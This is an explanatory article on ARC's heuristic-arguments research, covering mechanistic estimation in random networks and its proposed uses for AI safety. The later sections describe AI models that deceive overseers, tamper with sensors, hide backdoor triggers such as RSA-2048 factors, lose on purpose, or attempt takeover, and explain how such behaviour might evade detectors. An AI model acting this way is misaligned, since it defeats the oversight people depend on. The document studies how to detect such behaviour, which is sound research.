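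Because an explanation is of little use if nobody can find it, ARC has a second version, "train and explain". For every training algorithm that turns random choices into parameters θ, there should be an explaining algorithm that uses the same random choices to produce π, in at most a constant multiple of the training time. It would build up the explanation as training builds up structure in the network. Unlike the checker in the no-coincidence conjecture, G does not have to verify the explanation. If a training algorithm tried many random networks and kept one that was unusual by chance, a record of the training would show this, but the final weights might contain no short evidence of it.

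### The missing definition of "mechanistic"

Sampling meets the first two conditions without explaining anything, so the conjecture is substantive only because of the third, that the estimator be mechanistic. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Loosely, it means that the estimate must follow deductively from the structure of the network, and a rough test is whether the method avoids random or pseudorandom sampling. Nobody can strictly refute the principle while the word is undefined, so the evidence has to come from particular cases.

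ARC tried to replace the word "mechanistic" with a criterion that a computer can check. The squared error of sampling after N runs is proportional to 1/N, so its sum over all N is infinite. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does slightly better, enough for the sum of its squared errors to be finite. Researchers could then have looked for mechanistic estimators by searching for ones with a finite sum, a well-defined goal of the kind AI systems are good at.

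The conjecture is very likely false. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (4 December 2026), Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues announced that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample, which they verified in the proof checker Lean. The counterexample disproves a version of the conjecture that counts only how often the estimator looks something up. Disproving the version that counts computing time may require a standard kind of assumption about which problems are hard. ARC had put about a person-year of work into the conjecture. Hilton and colleagues call this a strategic mistake, because it was predictable that AI systems would soon be able to settle such a formal question.

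They regard the result as only a small setback for the matching sampling principle, which the counterexample does not refute. Their test had another weakness. Quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which spread their inputs evenly instead of drawing them at random, often have a finite total too, although ARC does not count them as mechanistic.

### Random half-spaces and random products

ARC's first success was on a geometric problem. Given k random directions in a space with many dimensions, the task is to estimate what fraction of all directions lies within 90 degrees of every one of them. Each condition holds for half of all directions, so the presumption of independence gives 2⁻ᵏ. The true fraction for a particular draw will differ from this. For example, if two directions are 60 degrees apart, a third of all directions lie within 90 degrees of both, rather than the quarter that independence predicts.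 The problem is equivalent to estimating how often all k neurons in a one-layer random network are active.

ARC's estimator handles the conditions one at a time. At each step, it takes a polynomial that approximates the product of the conditions so far, multiplies it by the next condition, and replaces the result with its best low-degree approximation. This replacement keeps the polynomial from growing too large. After the last condition, the estimator computes the polynomial's average exactly. The difficult part was making each replacement fast enough to compete with sampling.

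Hilton, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, extend the method to other averages of the form

M(c, x) = F(c₁, x) · F(c₂, x) ⋯ F(cₖ, x),

where the cᵢ are random. One case is the number of ways to satisfy a random logical formula, and another is the permanent of a random matrix of 0s and 1s. This doesn't contradict the hardness results for counting solutions, because the formulas are random and the estimator only has to be as accurate as sampling. Randomness also helps the method directly. The estimator knows what kinds of factors are still to come, so it can discard the information that is least likely to affect the final average.

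### Wide random networks

The most complete result so far is for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks that alternate matrix multiplications with a fixed non-linear function. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies a network with n neurons in each layer and every weight drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance 2/n. The task is to estimate that particular network's average output over standard normal inputs. Running the network once takes time proportional to n², so sampling takes time of about n²/ε² to reach a squared error of ε².

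Their method is cumulant propagation, adapted to networks. It works as follows:

1. Choose the highest order K of cumulants to track. A squared error of about 1/nᴷ requires order K.
2. Start with the inputs, which all have variance 1 and no other non-zero cumulants.
3. At each matrix multiplication, compute the new cumulants from the old ones. This step has an exact formula.
4. At each non-linear step, approximate the activation function with a polynomial suited to each neuron's estimated mean and variance, then use a truncated formula to get the cumulants of the result.
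5. After the last layer, return the estimated means.

Setting the higher cumulants to zero gave bad estimates for some of the small circuits in ARC's 2022 paper. It is much safer here because each neuron sums many randomly weighted values, so its input is close to Gaussian by the central limit theorem. The higher cumulants mostly shrink as the network gets wider.

Cumulants that include the same neuron more than once are an exception. The covariance of two different neurons is typically about 1/√n, but a neuron's covariance with itself doesn't shrink as n grows. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate these repeated terms separately and more accurately. When K is odd, they also track one extra number that summarizes the largest terms of the next order. When they removed both corrections, the squared error stopped falling with width, and the method was no longer competitive with sampling.

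Wu and colleagues prove that the basic method matches sampling's running time of O(n²/ε²), where n is the network's width and ε is the error tolerance. A version that stores the cumulants in compressed form takes only O(n/ε²). These results hold on average over random weights as the width grows, with the number of layers fixed. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, though they expect that more work would remove this restriction. It also requires that ε shrink no faster than some fixed power of 1/n, and for the faster version ε² must be at most about 1/n².

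The experiments used ReLU networks. At a width of 256, the compressed versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with 2 hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with 4. With 8 hidden layers, the version with K = 4 did worse than sampling. Quasi-Monte Carlo improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In wall-clock time, the new methods still beat sampling with 2 hidden layers but generally did less well, which the authors attribute mostly to unoptimized code.

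Cumulant propagation's main weakness is depth. Its squared error grew roughly as Lᴷ in the experiments, where L is the number of layers, so tracking more cumulants can make the estimate worse for deep networks of moderate width. Sampling's error, relative to the variance of the output, does not depend on L.

### A contest on deeper networks

In May 2026 ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge to find better algorithms for this task. Entrants could use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly predicted in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that the best possible algorithms would be mechanistic. The warm-up round used networks with 8 hidden layers and a width of 256. The first main round kept the width and raised the depth to 32 (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026), with a budget large enough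 to run each network on about 65,000 inputs.

The published entries from that round do not support ARC's prediction. *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, a survey by the participant jamesrahenry (2026), reports that the most accurate entries ran the network on carefully arranged sets of inputs and saved computation by skipping neurons that hardly ever fire. The strongest mechanistic entry in the survey's August update, from Team Puffi, used Wu and colleagues' method with K = 3 and added an approximation of the fourth-order cumulants that takes little compute. Its error was 77 percent lower than that of K = 3 alone and 48 percent lower than that of the full K = 4 method, which takes about 200 times as much compute. The entry's error was still eight times that of the best arrangements of inputs, and its official score was worse than that of plain random sampling.

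Team Puffi did better by combining the two approaches. It used a cumulant-based estimate of the values at the ninth layer to correct a sampling estimate of the final output, which reduced the error by about 18 percent.

The survey is limited evidence against ARC's approach. It is unofficial and covers only methods that entrants chose to describe. The first version of *A technique census of Phase 1* cites an entrant who found 864 submissions that scored better than their own, nearly all of them undocumented. The survey also leaves out the final round, which the organizers scheduled for 1 August to 19 September. The matching sampling principle is only a claim that a good mechanistic estimator exists, and entrants may not have found it. Still, no published method shows that ARC's approach can match sampling at 32 layers, even for random networks.

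### Rare outputs

Sampling is weakest on rare events. With N samples, it usually returns zero for anything much less likely than 1/N. Wu and colleagues tested this case by replacing the last non-linear step with a threshold, so that the network outputs 1 only when a value exceeds 3. The networks had a width of 256 and three ReLU layers before the threshold. With K = 3, cumulant propagation used about as much compute as 5,695 samples. Its typical error was under 30 percent for probabilities as low as about 1 in 570,000, a hundred times rarer than sampling could detect with the same compute. It remained more accurate than the alternatives down to about 1 in 50 million, where no method was much more accurate than an estimate of zero.

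Estimation is much harder for language models. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2025), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton studied small transformers with one, two and four layers. They drew random inputs from eight distributions, such as fragments of computer code, and tested methods for estimating how often a given token (a word or piece of a word) would be the model's top choice for the next token. They chose tokens whose probabilities, measured with about four billion samples, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times.

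One of the methods comes directly from the presumption of independence. It splits the model's final internal state into two parts, one along the direction that most easily produces the rare token and one containing everything else. It treats the two parts as independent, so each sample's first part can be paired with every sample's second part. This turns 65,536 real samples into about four billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the fraction of these that produce the token.

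The independence method beat ordinary sampling, but importance sampling did better. Importance sampling searches for inputs that make the rare token more likely, draws extra samples near them, and corrects for the oversampling. It works only if the search finds such inputs. Heuristic arguments are meant to cover the cases where the search fails, but in this experiment it usually succeeded well enough for importance sampling to be more accurate. The independence method still relies on samples for its starting data, so it isn't fully mechanistic. In a later talk, *Low probability estimation*, Hilton says the team then moved to theoretical work on simpler, randomly initialized networks.

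### Trained networks and real data

In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares the plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, because every network starts out random. The inductive step is to follow the changes made by training, which he expects to be much harder.

In a small experiment, Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, using cumulant propagation instead of samples to estimate how far apart the two were. The training worked, but training with random samples did slightly better for the same number of operations. Cumulant propagation has guarantees only for random weights, and training makes the weights less random. Its errors may also bias every training step in the same direction, whereas sampling errors tend to cancel out.

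ARC's first attempt at a trained case is a network with one very wide hidden layer, where only the second layer of weights is trained. Cumulant propagation can fail outright on such a network, because training may make the high-order cumulants the largest. ARC instead approximates the network's function with a polynomial and supplies the polynomial's coefficients as the explanation π. It believes an explaining algorithm could learn these coefficients during training. The estimator then has to sum an infinite series built from them. As of 2025, ARC could compute this sum by brute force when the hidden layer was enormously wider than the input, and was still looking for a faster method for other cases.

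For fully trained networks, Wu and colleagues suggest treating the weights as the sum of a structured part, selected by training, and a random part, but they leave the details to later work. Even for some random networks, nobody knows whether a mechanistic method can match sampling as the number of layers grows without limit, or as the required accuracy increases at a fixed width. Recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly, look even harder. They can in principle carry out any computation, so interesting structure can arise in them by chance, and an estimator for random ones would have to find that structure without being given an explanation of it. ARC thinks solving this case could be a large step towards the general principle.

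All of these methods also need a mathematical description of the inputs, such as a normal distribution, but for text or photographs there are usually only examples. One workaround is to have a generative model turn random noise into realistic inputs and treat that model as part of the network, but then the estimator has to handle a second large trained network.

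## Whether this could make AI systems safer: ARC's plan, the objections and the replies

ARC's 2022 paper discusses alignment only briefly, in an appendix, and Jenner noted in a review that November that ARC had put off a fuller discussion. In the appendix, ARC suggests that heuristic arguments could help estimate the chance of rare failures and distinguish cases where a model does the same thing for different reasons, but warns that neither use is straightforward. ARC wanted the second use mainly for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when its visible outputs could mislead.

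### The diamond in the vault

ARC's standard example is a diamond in a vault full of cameras. An AI model predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour. If it predicts a picture of the diamond, the diamond may be there, or someone may have tampered with the cameras or left a fake. The model's internal computation may well distinguish these cases, but the predicted picture is the same in all of them.

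Asking the model doesn't solve this, because people can only train it on questions they can answer themselves. On those questions, a model that gives true answers scores no better than one that gives the answers a person watching the cameras would believe.

In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), ARC proposed looking at how the model arrives at its prediction:

1. Collect many situations in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault.
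2. Find an explanation π of why the model predicts such a specific pattern in these situations: millions of pixels that form a diamond, consistent from every angle and stable over time.
3. When the model predicts a diamond on a new input, check whether π also accounts for this prediction.
4. If it doesn't, raise an alarm.

Suppose the model simulates physics. Then π might be that light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms, so each frame looks like the last. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the frames still match, but only because the thief copied the diamond's appearance, so the usual explanation no longer applies. ARC thinks this would hold even if the replica were perfect down to the atom. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't shift them, whereas here a huge disturbance happened to leave the arrangement unchanged.

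More generally, let f(x) be a number computed from the model's output on input x, and let E[f] be its average over the trusted data. For a new input x\*, the detector should estimate how much of the difference f(x\*) − E[f] comes from the same causes that make f vary on the trusted data. It should flag an input that the model handles differently, even if the input looks ordinary, and ignore a strange input that the model handles in the usual way. A standard anomaly detector looks for strange inputs instead.

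ARC hoped the same check would catch a model that behaves well in training only so that people will deploy it. Such a model's answers vary during training because its beliefs about the world vary, but after deployment they vary because its strategy has changed. On the podcast AXRP (2023), Mark Xu said the standard response to an alarm would be to take the system offline and retrain it on the kind of case where it went wrong. ARC admits this may not be enough if even a short shutdown would be a disaster, or if nobody can judge the flagged case.

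ARC also suggested a cleaner test that uses backdoors, which are hidden triggers that someone has trained into a model. A defender commits to a detection method, an attacker then inserts a backdoor, and the defender has to recognize the triggering inputs as they arrive. This should be much easier than finding a backdoor in advance, because the defender sees the trigger.

### Scoring an explanation

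Step 2 needs a way to tell good explanations from bad ones. ARC's proposal, which *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* sets out, is to add up two kinds of surprise, both in bits. One is how much in the explanation just happens to be true for no apparent reason. The other is how unlikely the phenomenon still is, given the explanation. If φ is the phenomenon and |π| is the surprise in the explanation, the best explanation is the one with the highest value of

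log₂ Ẽ(φ, π) − |π|.

ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with 8 input bits that outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs. Its top and bottom halves take the same inputs, and a final OR gate combines their outputs.

| What the explanation points out | Surprise in the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
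| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, every AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE on three quarters of random inputs, so noticing the final gate takes 1 bit and saves about 150. Noticing the NOT pattern saves barely more bits than it takes, but together with the last observation it shows that the bottom half is the exact negation of the top, so the final gate computes "A or not A", which is always true.

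An exhaustive check would prove the same fact, but it scores as badly as no explanation, because it gives no reason for the output to be TRUE in any of the 256 cases, and each case adds 1 bit. If a network has memorized its answers, though, a list of them can be the best available explanation. To judge whether a better explanation might exist, ARC compares the total number of bits with the amount of selection that went into producing the phenomenon. If the two match, there is no reason to look for a better one.

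ARC hopes to find low-surprise explanations with gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments used to train neural networks. But *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* calls surprise accounting an informal framework with many missing details.

One trial on a small trained network has been encouraging. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others trained a transformer to find the largest of several numbers and proved lower bounds on its accuracy. Their shorter proofs gave weaker bounds, because a proof must allow for the worst case in every interaction it doesn't analyze. ARC produced a heuristic explanation that approximates these interactions, and its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy. The explanation roughly follows one of the existing proofs, though, so the trial doesn't show that a program could find such explanations by itself.

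### Training against an estimated risk

Low probability estimation does not require anyone to define the "usual reason". It starts with a catastrophe detector C, which returns 1 if an output is catastrophic and 0 if not. C might be a team of existing AI models that investigates each output at length. For a model M and a distribution D of inputs, the task, as *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* defines it, is to estimate

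Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D,

even when this probability is too small to show up in samples.

The Alignment Research Center would use its estimate of the probability of catastrophe in adversarial training. One process would search for input distributions that make catastrophe more likely, while another would adjust the model to make it less likely. If the estimate came from sampling, the second process would have nothing to reduce once failures became too rare to appear in the samples. In his talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. An estimate based on the network's structure could reveal the risk before anyone has seen a failure, and training could then lower the estimate.

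### The plan in 2026

In June 2026 Michael Winer of ARC, writing in a personal capacity, described the organization's current plan in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. ARC would monitor a model's training, detect structure as it appears in the weights, and turn that structure into advice for an estimator of the kind the matching sampling principle calls for. The estimator would use this advice and a description of the likely inputs to estimate the chance of catastrophe. Developers would then train the model to lower the estimate.

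The reason for monitoring training comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading its code reveals nothing beyond what running it would. If a network's weights could hide an algorithm that well, nobody could recover it from the finished network, so ARC hopes to record each piece of structure as it forms during training. Winer admits that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of this step, and says that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

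Real inputs raise a different problem, because reasoning about a network can't show how often people ask for homework help. Winer replies that sampling is fine for learning about the world, and that only the analysis of the model itself has to avoid it. Training has optimized the model to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, but nobody has optimized the world's statistics to do that, except where data has been poisoned.

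The plan also needs a precise definition of what to align the model to. Winer considers this the most neglected part of ARC's work.

Mechanistic anomaly detection is now an optional addition to ARC's plan and is "mostly on the back burner". According to Winer, nobody has turned it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, let alone provided serious evidence for it. He can't say how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can, though many of his colleagues remain optimistic.

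This leaves a gap in the plan, because anomaly detection was the part meant to solve the diamond problem. If the catastrophe detector relies on the cameras, training a model to lower its estimated risk could also reward it for tampering with them.

### Which facts need an explanation

The most detailed criticism comes from David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and then published three posts on its plans. ARC recommended them in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* (2025).

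Matolcsi worries most that some of what a network does can't be explained by anything inside the network. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and anyone explaining the model has to accept this as a brute fact. But if they may also accept as a brute fact that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to, they will miss the deception that ARC wants to find. Matolcsi did not see how to decide which brute facts to allow.

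Explaining too much is also a problem. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has not connected the two. A search that rewards deeper explanations might use up its budget rediscovering gravity before it finds anything dangerous.

Hilton at first hoped to set real-world data aside and start with purely mathematical tasks. He later agreed with Matolcsi that no realistic use in alignment can avoid real-world data, because any model worth worrying about will have learned from it. He still thought it would be easier to first work out what an explanation is.

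Christiano gave a bolder answer in 2026. ARC now aims to explain everything that a computation does by itself, and to take only facts about the data as given, preferring simple ones. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model, so a search for simple facts would not find it. Details with no structure don't need to go into π, because the estimator can work them out with more computing time.

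I find no obvious flaw in this answer, but it makes the job of explaining networks much larger.

ARC is far from finishing that job. Christiano says in the discussion below his *Returning to ARC* (2026) that ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard. He says it would be "a huge milestone" to succeed on AlgZoo, a collection of tiny networks trained on tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list.

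### Telling unusual cases from dangerous ones

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), Matolcsi imagines that a robber sends a swarm of nanobots to take the diamond, and that the AI guarding it builds its own swarm and shoots them down before they leave the vault. The diamond is safe for a reason that never occurred in the training data. His colleagues agreed that such cases would probably cause false alarms, but disagreed about how strange a case would have to be. Matolcsi suspects that a new type of drill might be enough to cause one.

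A looser definition of the usual reason could miss real betrayals. A model that wants power behaves well in training because that helps it gain power, and it may later turn on people for what is, in a sense, the same reason.

ARC's proposed solution relies on the fact that half-finished tampering can make the cameras' pictures contradict each other. If the AI carries out only half of an honest plan, the cameras may show an empty vault, but their pictures will be consistent. If it carries out only half of a tampering plan, one camera may show a diamond and another may not. So if the model predicts contradictory pictures when only part of a plan is carried out, the plan probably involves tampering.

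Matolcsi calls this a clever idea but doubts that it has much to do with heuristic arguments. It may fail if the AI hires people to do the tampering, because then the tampering either happens completely or not at all. It can also wrongly flag an honest AI. If a robber attacks two cameras and the AI defends both, carrying out half of the AI's plan leaves one camera working and one compromised, so their pictures again contradict each other. ARC acknowledged this problem and had no solution.

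ARC also studied an easier version, called safe distillation, in which it is clear what counts as an anomaly. A slow, trusted model T gives the right answers, and a faster, untrusted model U is trained to give the same ones. The detector has to flag cases where U's answer differs from T's, using no more time than U takes. Matolcsi doubts that even this is feasible. In his chess example, T searches every possible continuation of the game, while U is a neural network that quickly picks good moves. He can't imagine explaining why they agree, or catching U losing on purpose, by matching parts of U to parts of T.

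Christiano's view of chess suggests a way to avoid the matching. An explanation of a network's play has to include whatever makes trying to win effective. The chance of winning estimated from it should therefore fall in games where the network isn't trying, even though no part of the explanation would be labeled "not trying". Similarly, the estimated chance that an investigation would find something badly wrong should rise sharply when a model starts to take over. Christiano concedes that this fails if the model could fool the investigators too. ARC would then have to refer to the causes of what people observe, and he has only a partial idea of how to do that.

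### Triggers too rare to train against

Matolcsi's *Low Probability Estimation* raises a problem with the presumption of independence. Suppose a model misbehaves only on prompts that are extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. Treating the properties as independent gives a probability of (2/10,000)³, or 8 in a trillion. In reality they may well be correlated because of how people write prompts, but the network may contain no information about this correlation.

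ARC replies that the estimate only has to reflect what the model itself knows. Matolcsi finds this reasonable as a standard, but after a year at ARC he still could not say what it means. If it means the probability that a scheming model explicitly assigns to getting a chance to strike, extracting that number is the same problem as eliciting latent knowledge.

A model could also pick a trigger that nobody can produce in advance. Christiano's example is a model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. Any distribution of inputs that people construct today gives those factors an astronomically small probability. Even a perfect estimate of the risk would therefore be almost zero, and training the model to lower that estimate would be unlikely to change its plan. ARC accepts that it needs a more sophisticated method for this case,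 and Matolcsi knew of no proposal for one. Winer's idea of adding facts to the estimator's advice as the model learns them does not obviously help, since the model hasn't learned the factors either.

### Logic, statistics and cryptography

Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician who spent about three months at ARC on a work trial, had a more basic objection. In *Steelmanning heuristic arguments*, he recalls thinking that logic and statistical modelling could not be combined into one formal system, because the independence of certain bits in a circuit is itself a mathematical claim that someone has to prove for that circuit. He had also sketched an argument that logic with heuristic arguments added can only be ordinary logic, perhaps with extra axioms.

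Vaintrob has since withdrawn part of this criticism, after a conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. If every surprising behavior of a circuit has a reason in its code, a full account of those reasons has to include both kinds of reason. A circuit might always output 0 because a component tests cases of a true theorem, or it might output more 1s than 0s because its last layer has more OR gates than AND gates. Vaintrob also responds to his own argument about axioms by pointing out that equations in whole numbers can encode all of logic too, yet mathematicians have useful methods specific to such equations.

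He still expects any fully general version of the no-coincidence principle to fail, because some true statements have no proof and cryptography can hide the reason for a behavior from anyone without the key. He also thinks heuristic arguments are unlikely to catch deception that relies on cryptography. He advised spending less effort on universal questions and more on particular systems, which is closer to what ARC has since done with random networks.

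### How likely ARC is to succeed

Matolcsi puts the chance that the ambitious plan works at about 0 percent, though he admits he is nervous about sounding overconfident. He recalls that ARC staff usually said 10 to 20 percent. He thinks the research might still produce a useful technique along the way. Hilton expects that a theory of heuristic arguments good enough to apply to neural networks would be useful for something. He treats anomaly detection and low probability estimation as test cases, and his argument for the work doesn't depend on either.

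Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, thinks ARC has about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He divides the plan into two bets. He thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations. He gives less than even odds to the second bet, that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. If the second bet is right, explaining a neural network would be about as hard as training it.

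Christiano thinks the plan is worth trying anyway because other methods may fail. He estimates a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarizes Christiano's view that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. Christiano expects ARC's work over the next few years to cut the risk of an AI takeover by a relative couple of percent, for example from 20 percent to 19.6 percent. If the plan is going to fail, he sees a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.
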